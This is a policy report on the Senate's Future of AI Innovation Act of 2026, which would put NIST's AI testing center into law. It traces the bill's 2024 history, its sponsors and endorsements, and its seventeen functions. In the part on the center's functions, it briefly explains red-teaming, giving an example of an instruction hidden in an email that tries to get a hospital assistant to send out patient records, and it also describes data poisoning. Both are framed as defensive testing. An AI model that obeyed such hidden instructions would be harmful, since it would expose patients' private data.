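# The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026: the Senate bill to put the US government's AI testing center into law

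## What is the AI center, and what would it mean to put it into law?

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* is a U.S. Senate bill that would write the federal government's AI testing center into law. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it as S. 3952 on February 26, 2026. Its cosponsors are Maria Cantwell of Washington and John Hickenlooper of Colorado, both Democrats, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where Cantwell is the senior Democrat.

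The bill would write an existing center into law. When Young introduced it, the center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and tested AI models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Commerce Department, not Congress, created the center by announcement under one president, then renamed it and changed its mission the same way under the next. The same four senators tried to put the center into law in 2024, but that bill stalled after clearing committee, as Axios reported in *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*.

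### A measurement agency that tests AI models

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff work out how to measure things reliably and help industries agree on common technical practices. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI model, fine a developer or order a product off the market. NIST's June 2025 overview, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, traces the agency's AI work to mandates from Congress, presidential orders, and the needs of industry, researchers and other agencies.

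The most important of those mandates came in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. In it, Congress directed NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to help organizations manage the risks of their AI systems. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee briefing paper for a January hearing, notes that the framework is voluntary.

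A voluntary standard is an agreed technical practice that nobody has to follow unless another law or a contract requires it. Suppose NIST publishes a method for testing whether a customer-service chatbot leaks account details. A bank can ignore the method, or it can write into its next purchase contract that the seller's chatbot must pass the test. The seller then has a legal duty to the bank, not to NIST. Standards can spread widely this way even when the agency that publishes them has no power to punish.

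One reason for such an agency to test the most capable AI models is that testing them is a measurement problem. Asking a model a thousand chemistry questions is much easier than interpreting its score, which depends on which questions the testers chose, who or what graded the answers, and how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's best performance. NIST's December 2025 recruitment notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, lists this kind of work: checking whether benchmarks are statistically valid, examining the practice of using one AI model to grade another, and estimating the uncertainty in results.

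NIST's lack of regulatory power probably also makes developers more willing to share unreleased models. These models are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and sharing them with an agency that cannot penalize the developer is less risky than sharing them with one that can. The drawback is that NIST cannot require developers to share them.

### From safety institute to standards center

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023. That day, in *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities in Historic Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, the Commerce Department described its share of the work as combining standards and evaluation skills with reporting requirements and voluntary measures. On November 1, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial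 Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department announced the new body that would do much of this work.

That announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), gave the institute the lead on "AI safety and trust", particularly on evaluating the most advanced models. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments in which researchers could study emerging risks and address known harms. The announcement came the week Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the department promised to cooperate with the UK's own AI Safety Institute.

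In early 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the center's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). A year after Biden's order, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported about 280 members in a consortium that brought outside organizations into the AI safety work.

No statute backed any of this. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 of the previous administration's executive actions, including Executive Order 14110. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order. Agency heads were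 to "suspend, revise, or rescind" whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance. The new order also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

Neither order mentioned the safety institute by name. The order it was meant to help carry out had been revoked, and the new Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would now decide whether to keep it.

Lutnick kept it and changed it. On Tuesday, June 3, 2025, he announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would no longer face such limits. The center would stay inside NIST, as industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing, with six tasks:

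- develop security guidelines with the rest of NIST and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
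- look for security holes in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert malicious behavior;
- coordinate evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

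The two announcements show that MacKenzie is right about how the center works, while Carvao has the better account of its purpose. The center stayed in NIST, and it still works with companies voluntarily and evaluates advanced models. But its subject matter changed. The new announcement dropped authenticating AI-generated content and the promise to address known harms, and much of it is about rivalry with other countries, which was barely present in 2023. The word "demonstrable" also narrows the center's scope, since some of the risks that worried the institute's founders had not yet been demonstrated. The most important fact for the bill is that a cabinet secretary could make these changes just by issuing a statement.

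### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump had ordered appeared on July 23, 2025, as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". By NIST's count, it gave the center seventeen tasks. These vary widely in size and are spread among jobs for a dozen other agencies in the plan's text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

The center's heaviest responsibility is to lead the government's evaluation of frontier models, the most capable ones, for national security risks. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons among these risks, along with new kinds of security vulnerability. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) placed the plan's section on these evaluations first among the recommendations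 he welcomed, and credited the White House with recognizing that frontier systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

The center is also to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to help the intelligence agencies gather information on foreign AI projects. Its research tasks include a program with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, on understanding how AI systems reach their outputs, keeping them under control and hardening them against attack. Its supporting work includes helping to set standards for high-security data centers, preparing for AI incidents and sharing threat information with operators of critical infrastructure.

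The White House also wanted NIST, including the center, to publish guidance that federal agencies could use to do their own evaluations of AI systems, and wanted the center to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The plan adds that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This is a second way a voluntary method can gain force, because an agency with legal power can decide to rely on a test that NIST wrote.

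In the same part of the plan, the White House recommended that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation pay for AI testbeds in fields such as agriculture, transportation and healthcare. The Senate bill defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism, "virtual or otherwise", equipped for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing. For example, testers could let an AI agent look for weaknesses in a mock control system for a water utility. They could restore the system to the same starting state before each trial. Unlike a public demonstration on a live network, this would let a second team repeat the test and let testers compare two models under identical conditions.

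By December 2025 the center had offices in San Francisco and Washington and was recruiting engineers, biologists and cybersecurity experts for what NIST called "a startup within government". Leading companies were voluntarily bringing it their most capable models before release. All seventeen tasks appeared in the plan as "recommended policy actions", which the president who approved them or his successor could withdraw.

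### What a statute would change

Codifying the center would mean writing it into statute. It now exists only by executive decision, so a Commerce secretary with the president's backing can close it, rename it, move its staff or change its purpose without a vote in Congress. The executive branch made nearly all of these kinds of changes between 2023 and 2025, though it did not close the center. NIST's website now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years.

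Section 101 of S. 3952 would add a new section 22B to the law that governs NIST. Within 90 days of enactment, NIST's director would have to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation within the institute. Its mission would be to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The section does not mention NIST's existing center, which NIST would presumably re-establish to meet the requirement.

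The bill uses the word "shall", which in a statute creates a duty, where "may" would leave a choice. Once the bill became law, no secretary could lawfully abolish the center or change its official name without another act of Congress. That would take majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A secretary could add work that fits within the center's mission, but replacing the mission would also take an act of Congress.

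NIST's own risk framework is a useful test of how much protection this would give in practice, because Congress ordered the framework by statute, while Biden ordered the 2023 work by executive order. Trump could cancel Biden's order with one line in a list. He could not cancel the 2020 law that way, and both of his January 2025 orders carry the standard clause leaving intact "the authority granted by law" to any department or agency. The framework survived, but six months after those orders, the White House's Action Plan recommended that NIST revise it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The law protected the framework's existence but left much of its content to whoever was in charge.

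A codified center would be in a similar position. Presidents would still choose the officials above it, and those officials would still decide how well to staff each of its duties, but they could no longer drop a duty altogether. For example, the Action Plan only recommends twice-yearly meetings on evaluation methods, so an administration could stop holding them. The bill lists semiannual meetings with agencies and companies among the center's functions. A NIST director who stopped holding them would be neglecting a legal duty, and the oversight committees could call the director to account.

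Putting the center into law would not make it a regulator. Under the bill's rule of construction, nothing in the new section gives NIST's director any enforcement authority that the director did not have the day before enactment. Companies that can already refuse to share a model could still do so if the bill passed.

Support for giving AI policy some basis in statute extends well beyond the bill's sponsors. At a September 2025 hearing, published as *AI've Got a Plan* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, highlighted testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the executive branch "can only go so far" alone. Cruz agreed that Congress had to legislate. He then set out five priorities, including faster permitting, free speech and an end to conflicting state rules, but did not mention the center.

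### Permission to spend and money to spend

The sponsors' announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, says the bill "authorizes" the center. In Congress, an authorization is a law that creates or permits a program and may cap its funding, but it does not supply the money. That takes a separate law, called an appropriation, which usually covers one fiscal year. Different committees write the two kinds of law.

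Suppose Congress passes a law that creates a testing center and authorizes $40 million for it next year. The authorization permits funding but doesn't provide it. If Congress then appropriates $15 million, the center can spend only $15 million. If Congress appropriates nothing, the center still exists in law, but its parent agency must either find money elsewhere in its budget, where the rules allow, or leave the center with almost no staff.

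Conversely, Congress can give NIST $15 million that the agency may use for AI testing without having passed a law that creates a testing center, and NIST can run a center with that money. The center has operated in roughly this way since 2023. Executive orders cannot provide money that Congress has not appropriated, and both of Trump's January 2025 orders are to be implemented "subject to the availability of appropriations".

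Section 101 of S. 3952 would require the center by law but does not set or cap its budget, so the bill has no equivalent of the $40 million in the example.

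## Where did the bill come from, and who backs it?

S. 3952 is the second version of a bill that passed committee in 2024 but died without a full Senate vote. Most of its structure comes from the committee's rewrite that year. In 2026 the sponsors gave the center its Trump-era name, added ten functions and removed a contentious Republican amendment.

Cantwell and Young had already produced one AI law together, the FUTURE of AI Act of 2020. It created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts who advise the government. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026) traces parts of the current bill, including its coalition with allied governments on AI standards, to the panel's reports.

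### The institute the senators first proposed

Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the first version as S. 4178 on April 18, 2024, with Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn. The AI Safety Institute was less than six months old. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), contains both the April text and the committee's replacement.

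The April text would have created a more self-sufficient body than the 2026 bill would. A director reporting directly to the head of NIST could have hired staff, signed contracts, made grants and accepted gifts, though not from foreign governments. The institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, help the government adopt AI, and promote standards and innovation.

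The senators listed twenty functions for the institute. It would research how to measure the safety, explainability and privacy of AI systems, and examine what happens to a foundation model (one that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt) after someone retrains it. It would help agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm. It would also write voluntary guidelines on protecting privacy rights and on documenting the data and models behind AI products.

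None of this would have bound companies, and the April text already had the clause denying NIST new enforcement authority. Three large developers, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, endorsed the bill the week the committee took it up, according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*.

### The July 2024 markup

The committee pulled this bill from a markup scheduled for May 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and decides whether to send it to the full chamber. By late July Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda. One would have replaced the whole text of this bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). An industry source told Axios that Cantwell and Cruz were negotiating over which bills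 to take up and how to change them.

At the committee's July 31 meeting, Cantwell and Young offered a substitute, meaning a full replacement text, which the committee amended and approved by voice vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records a 19–7 roll call that day on another AI bill, the CREATE AI Act. Voice votes aren't tallied, so we can't tell how many members opposed this bill.

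Cruz told the committee that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", as MeriTalk reported, and objected to Biden's order because it had NIST guiding agencies and industry toward standards "by which to regulate AI". In the opening remarks that Transformer quoted, he accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of exaggerating the dangers of their own products and then asking the government to save them. He called those existential dangers "all theoretical" and warned that Congress could handicap American companies in a race with China.

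The bill gave nobody new power to regulate, so Cruz's objection depended on what other agencies might later do with the institute's work. A regulator can decide to rely on a voluntary test. But the same objection would apply to much of what NIST has published on AI, including the risk framework that Congress ordered in 2020.

MeriTalk reported that several of his amendments aimed at Biden's order failed, while Transformer reported that several others passed. The amendment that drew the most attention became section 304 of the committee's text. It would have required the president, within seven days of enactment, to bar federal agencies from requiring, recommending or encouraging any of thirteen "concepts or rules". Nine were general statements about race, sex and merit, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist. The other four were about AI, including the idea that developers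 should assess a system for disparate impact (unequal effects on different groups) before releasing it.

Section 304 would have conflicted with the institute's job. If NIST staff had found a good way to measure whether a résumé-screening model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, the directive would probably have stopped NIST from recommending that developers run that test before release to keep their systems fair. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that the amendment was meant to undo protections in Biden's order.

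The committee's other changes got less attention, but several still shape the bill today. The committee cut the institute's functions from twenty to seven and its mission from three parts to one. It removed the institute's director and the director's powers to hire, make grants and accept gifts. It also dropped the work on privacy rights, harmful incidents and documentation. It changed the April text's call for "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI to "reliable and secure". This removed safety from the institute's duties ten months before Lutnick renamed the institute to drop the word.

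The committee also added provisions to let companies keep confidential material out of public records requests and to bar entities controlled by certain foreign governments from using the institute's resources. Another provision would keep China out of the international coalition until the US trade representative found that China was keeping its World Trade Organization commitments.

### How the first bill died

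The committee acted just before the August recess in an election year. The law firm Mintz thought passage unlikely in that Congress. Its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) suggested that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer would try to attach AI provisions to a must-pass year-end bill. DLA Piper's lawyers thought that bill would probably be the annual defense authorization.

By the end of the year, Schumer, Republicans Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds, Democrat Ben Ray Luján and independent Kyrsten Sinema had joined the original four senators in backing the bill. But it did not make it into the defense bill amid resistance from Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans, Axios reported when the senators revived the AI bill.

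Cantwell formally reported the amended text on December 18, 2024, nearly five months after the markup and about two weeks before that Congress ended. She did so "without written report", according to the action history on LegiList. Committees often file a report that explains a bill section by section, and courts and agencies sometimes consult it later. The committee filed none for S. 4178, so it left no official explanation of why it cut so much of the April text.

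### The 2024 and 2026 texts compared

The table sets the two 2024 texts beside the U.S. Senate's print of S. 3952.

| Provision | April 2024, as introduced | December 2024, as reported | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Mission | Voluntary best practices; federal adoption of AI; standards and innovation | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems | Same as December 2024 |
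| Safety | In the name and the duties | In the name; duties refer to "reliable and secure" AI | Not in the name; duties refer to "secure" AI |
| Functions | 20 | 7 | 17 |
| Testbeds | NIST leads; no end date | NIST and the Energy Department lead jointly; program ends after 7 years | Same as December 2024, plus a hackathon |
| Funding | No sum; director may accept gifts | No sum for the institute; a new nonprofit foundation to support NIST | No sum, gifts or foundation |
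| Hiring | NIST's limit on specially paid technical experts rises from 15 to 30; director may also hire staff | Limit rises from 15 to 30 | Limit rises from 15 to 30 |
| Outside fellows | No restriction | Signed certifications and yearly audits | Same as December 2024 |
| Directive on race, sex and equity | None | Thirteen barred concepts | None |

The rule on outside fellows dates from the 2024 committee stage. It covers anyone who works for an agency without being a federal employee, including contractors and consultants. Before a fellow does any AI work under the bill, the fellow and the agency head would both have to certify that the fellow will not perform "inherently governmental functions", which the law reserves for government employees. Inspectors general would audit the arrangement every year and report who pays the fellows. The committee seems to have worried that outside funders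 could gain influence over AI policy by paying for staff.

In 2026, the sponsors also kept the 2024 provisions for shared leadership of the testbeds, a seven-year limit on them, confidentiality rules and the exclusion of China.

Young's office attributes the new material to Trump's AI Action Plan and to what it calls the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. The text supports this. The center's functions now include two items from the plan, twice-yearly meetings and guidance for agencies that run their own evaluations. Similarly, the plan calls for preparing for AI incidents, and the bill includes a toolkit for responding to cyber incidents that involve AI. The list of possible prize competitions now includes interpretability, control and robustness, the subjects of a research program in the plan. The bill would also require American officials to promote approaches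 to AI governance abroad that "counter influence from foreign adversaries".

The sponsors left the plan's study of Chinese models out of the center's seventeen functions. S. 3952 also keeps some language from before the rewrite, including a citation of Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 in its section on public datasets.

The 2026 bill drops two parts of the 2024 text. It drops Cruz's directive, probably because Republicans no longer needed it once Trump had reversed Biden's AI policies. Its removal also means Democrats don't have to sponsor it. The bill also drops the Foundation for Standards and Metrology, a nonprofit that could have raised private money for NIST's work. NIST could have given the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. Without it, the 2026 bill gives the center fewer possible sources of money than either 2024 text did.

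The sponsors' publicity does not reflect these changes. Young's office and the Senate Commerce Committee both promise that the center will develop "clear transparency documentation standards" for AI systems. The April 2024 bill included that duty, but the committee removed it that year and the sponsors did not put it back.

### The corrected reprint

The official text of S. 3952 is a star print, a corrected reprint that replaces a bill's first printing and is marked with a small star. The printer's line at the foot of each page is dated March 20, 2026, about three weeks after the bill was introduced.

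The reprint has no note of what it corrected. The draft that the sponsors posted in February names only Young and Cantwell, while the reprint names all four senators. The correction may have been to add the two missing names, but this is a guess, because the draft was not the first official printing.

The star print, a corrected reprint of the bill, still contains errors. It uses "Information" instead of "Infrastructure" in the name of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It also requires a study of prize competitions under section 5108, but the bill would create no such section, and the competitions are in section 5107. The 2024 text had the same wrong section number.

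### The sponsors' reasons

Young presents the bill as a matter of national leadership, saying he wants AI to develop in a way that "reflects American values and supports U.S. innovation". Ripon Advance's *Young, Blackburn offer bipartisan bill to spur AI innovation in America* quoted a 2024 statement from him that was nearly the same but referred to "our democratic values".

Cantwell focuses more on what the center would do. She expects government and private experts to write voluntary standards, build assessment tools and run tests. She says this work will keep the United States competitive "for decades to come" and help companies and consumers use AI safely. The Commerce Committee's announcement, which lists her first, presents the bill as building on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Biden signed. Unlike Young's announcement, it counts civil society among the bill's partners and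 leaves out his reference to Trump's plan.

Of the sponsors, Hickenlooper stays closest to the bill's original purpose. In *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2026), he calls for "responsible innovation" and says the bill empowers the "U.S. AI Safety Institute", a name the Commerce Department had dropped almost nine months earlier. The quotation may be an old one, but it shows that the bill's purpose has changed little for at least one sponsor.

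None of these announcements quotes Blackburn, but her office's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads* (2024) described the aim of that year's bill as maintaining American leadership in the global race to develop AI.

### The endorsements and what the backers want

The Commerce Committee published statements from eight organizations. Three are technology trade associations: the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Business Software Alliance and TechNet. The other five are think tanks and advocacy groups. None is an individual company or university, although the bill would benefit both. Sponsors choose which statements to publish, so these show what supporters want but are weak evidence of how widely others share their views.

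SIIA has the most specific complaint. Its head of public policy, Paul Lekas, says in *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026) that NIST lacks the resources of the UK AI Security Institute, which has "10x more staff and 10x more funding". He must mean the center, since NIST as a whole is far larger than the British institute. Lekas says the bill provides "needed authorities" for the center. But he describes a shortage of staff and money, and the bill sets no budget for the center. It helps with staffing mainly by raising the limit on technical experts, which applies to all of NIST.

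His members have good reasons to back it anyway. SIIA belongs to NIST's existing AI consortium, and the bill would require a consortium and make NIST's director consult it at least once a quarter. Software companies would have a regular say in the tests that their customers may later ask them to pass. The Business Software Alliance wants evaluation standards led by the US government and more international cooperation, which it expects to build trust and speed up adoption. A company that sells in many countries saves money if one set of tests satisfies most of its buyers. TechNet's statement is about infrastructure, talent and a policy framework, and does not mention the center.

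The developers of the most capable models can easily support the bill. Government experts could test their models, with legal protection for confidential material, and the companies could still refuse testing. Cruz would see their support as big companies shaping the rules in their own favor. Smaller companies may have more to gain from the public datasets and testbeds, because they are less able to pay for their own.

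The groups that worry most about AI's risks want measures that last. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that American leadership "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted". He describes the bill as "codifying federal standards", which overstates it, because the bill would put the center into law but leave its standards voluntary. He also asks Congress to follow it with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families, so for a group like his the bill would be a first step. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a milder endorsement, praising the standards, the testbeds and closer cooperation among government, industry, academia and civil society.

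The remaining three backers care more about the government's own capacity. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the center the government's "core in-house capacity for measuring and evaluating frontier AI systems". He says the bill fits the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science. This is a useful argument with Republicans who saw the 2024 version as Biden's project. Austin Carson of SeedAI values the lasting links the bill would create between agencies, companies and researchers. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, emphasizes research and public data and urges Congress to pass the bill this session.

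None of the eight asks for mandatory testing.

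## What would the center have to do under the bill?

Section 101 would give the center a name, a mission and seventeen functions, but it would not make any testing mandatory. Most of the functions involve advising or helping people, who would not have to follow the advice. The section would also restrict what the center can do with information from companies, in one respect more tightly than current practice does.

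### The name and the mission

NIST's director would have 90 days from enactment to set up the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. Because the bill fixes that name, NIST would have to drop the name CAISSI, which was already in use when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared in October.

The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. Standards development organizations, the mostly private bodies in which companies, researchers and governments negotiate technical standards, could use those practices but would not have to. For example, if the center worked out a good way to measure how often a medical chatbot invents drug doses, a standards organization could adopt the method, change it or ignore it.

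Section 101 does not create a post for a head of the center, and "the Director" in that section means the director of NIST. Section 104 does refer to a director of the center. That reference may be left over from the April 2024 bill, which did create one.

### The seventeen functions

The table groups the functions by subject and keeps the letters from the U.S. Senate's print.

| Subject | Function | What the center would work on | What it would have to produce |
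|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A | Assessing AI systems from public or volunteered information | Guidelines and best practices |
| Attack and defense testing | B | Supporting red-teaming; coordinating with allies on testbeds | Nothing specific |
| | D | Blue-teaming; work with industry on reliability | A blue-teaming capability |
| Security | C | Weaknesses in the systems used to build and train models | Published tools and guidelines |
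| | J | Safeguards against cyberattacks on AI systems | Nothing: "examining" only |
| | L | Cyber incidents that involve AI | A toolkit |
| | O | Weak points in the supply of chips and other hardware | Nothing: "examining" only |
| Weapons | K | Safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Nothing: "examining" only |
| Synthetic content | E | Detecting, labeling and tracing AI-generated material | Tools and voluntary guidelines |
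| Measurement | F | Metrics and methods for testing AI | A catalog of existing methods; documentation of tools |
| | N | Quality of scientific data used in training | Best practices |
| | Q | Techniques and metrics that promote AI development | Nothing specific: "identify" only |
| Work with others | G | Coordination with foreign counterparts | Nothing specific |
| | H | Federal agencies' own evaluations | Resources for agencies |
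| | I | Sharing evaluation methods; speeding up national standards | Two meetings a year |
| Outliers | M | Occupations that need AI training | A list |
| | P | Government use of AI against fraud | Nothing: "examining" only |

Eight of the functions (A, C, E, F, H, L, M and N) would require the center to produce something in writing. Four others (J, K, O and P) only require it to examine a subject. That could mean anything from an afternoon of reading journal articles to a year of laboratory work, and the center would not have to report its findings to anyone. Apart from the twice-yearly meetings, no function has a deadline.

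Only function C explicitly requires the center to publish anything, and it covers security advice rather than test results. This is a significant gap because the center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August, Congress began asking why. Under the bill, the center could carry out all seventeen functions and still publish as little about individual models as it does now.

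### Testing models

Function A comes closest to the center's best-known work. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the center test their models before release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

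The bill would allow this work to continue but would not clearly require it. Section 101 does not mention frontier models, national security or testing before release, and it defines "foundation model" but never uses the term. A NIST director could probably satisfy function A by having staff assess a few chatbots already on the market. The director could also give the center other work, because its functions "include" the seventeen listed and so are not limited to them.

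The sponsors left the center's work on Chinese models off the list, but the same function would cover much of it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* notes that the center published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. Testers don't need a Chinese developer's cooperation if they can download its model or use it online.

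Functions B and D cover two kinds of security testing. In red-teaming, testers attack an AI system to find out how it fails. Blue-teaming, as the bill defines it, is an independent review of an organization's defenses, with advice on how to fix them. If a hospital had an AI assistant that reads email and schedules appointments, a red team might hide an instruction in an email to see whether the assistant would send out patient records. A blue team would look at how the hospital had set up the assistant and might recommend cutting off its access to records it doesn't need.

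The bill has the center "supporting" red-teaming but "establishing" blue-teaming capabilities, so the center has a firmer duty on blue-teaming, which is defensive work. It could support red-teaming by sharing methods with companies that test their own models.

### Security and weapons

Under Function C, the center would help people who maintain the systems that developers use to create or train models. It would help them find weaknesses and stop attacks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted examples into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The function covers both physical security and cybersecurity. It does not mention model theft, but advice that keeps intruders out of a training system should also make its models harder to steal.

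Function K covers the "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "energy-security" threats, but it requires less than that subject suggests. "Unintended" must mean unintended by the developer, since a terrorist would be using the model deliberately. The center would have to examine safeguards, such as filters that block questions about nerve agents, but it would not have to find out whether a particular model can help someone make a nerve agent. The bill leaves that kind of testing mainly to the separate testbed program, which NIST would run with the Energy Department.

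### Labels, metrics and help for agencies

Under function E, the center would develop ways to detect AI-generated images, audio, video and text, and to trace where content came from. One method is watermarking, which embeds hard-to-remove information about the content's origin. This function would restore work that Lutnick's 2025 announcement left out.

Function F is the closest on the list to NIST's traditional work. The center would catalog the metrics that industry and academia already use, test whether they work, and document tools for assessing reliability, accuracy and robustness. Checking the metrics is useful because a high score may show only that a model was trained on the test questions. The bill allows the center to do this by "coordinating or developing" metrics, so it could leave much of the new work to others.

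The sponsors took several functions almost word for word from Trump's AI Action Plan, but some of their changes matter. The plan, as AGORA reproduces it, called for giving agencies resources to evaluate AI systems both for their own missions and "for compliance with existing law". Function H keeps only the part about missions. An agency that enforces the law could still argue that enforcement is its mission, but the bill does not suggest that reading.

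The plan's twice-yearly meetings were for federal agencies and the research community. Function I replaces the research community with the private sector, so university researchers would no longer be explicitly invited.

The bill adapts the plan more clumsily in function Q. Under the plan, NIST's consortium would create new measurement science to help identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". Function Q keeps the techniques and metrics but omits the science meant to identify them. Function N gives the center work on data quality that the plan had assigned to a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government.

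The center has already started on function H without a law. In March 2026 it joined a partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The center will help GSA choose benchmarks, interpret the results and test models in real federal workflows. NIST and GSA will also write checklists that other agencies can use. This may be one of the center's more powerful roles, because a company that wants federal customers has a reason to do well on the tests those customers use.

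Unlike the other functions, M and P have little to do with the center's stated mission of assessing AI systems. The center would list high-priority occupations for AI training, in consultation with the labor secretary, and examine how the government could use AI against fraud. Labor Department staff seem better placed to write the list.

### The consortium and the testing standards

NIST's director would have 180 days from enactment to set up a consortium to support the center. Its members would come from universities, federal laboratories, civil society and companies of all sizes, including those that develop, deploy, evaluate or use AI systems. The director would have to consult the consortium at least once a quarter but would not have to follow its advice. Section 101 does not cover how many members the consortium should have, how the director should choose them or whether the public could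 attend its meetings.

The director would also have to report every year to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee on what the consortium's members had contributed. This is the only regular report that section 101 requires, and it would not have to cover the center's findings. The director could meet the requirement by listing which companies had lent experts or supplied data, without naming any model the center had tested. The bill's other progress report covers the testbeds and a materials science program.

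Separately, the director would have to "support and contribute to" voluntary, consensus-based standards for testing the components of AI systems. Consensus-based means that the participants in a standards organization negotiate a text until they broadly agree on it. The bill lists six areas for these standards:

- the physical infrastructure for training or developing AI, including cloud infrastructure;
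- the physical infrastructure for operating it, also including cloud infrastructure;
- training data;
- data for evaluating whether a trained model works and deserves trust;
- trained or partly trained models, and the software built on them;
- human-in-the-loop testing, in which people take part in the test.

The last area covers something automated tests miss. A model might answer medical questions well by itself and still make doctors worse at their jobs if they stop checking its answers. Testers have to watch doctors use the model to find that out.

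The director would address these areas "as the Director considers appropriate", and so could skip some of them. But the list shows that the sponsors want standards for more than finished models. Two systems running the same model can carry very different risks if one keeps its data on a badly protected server.

### The bar on foreign-controlled entities

Entities owned, controlled or influenced by a "covered nation" could not use any of the center's resources. The term comes from a defense procurement law and refers to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST's director would work with other agencies on criteria for deciding which entities are barred.

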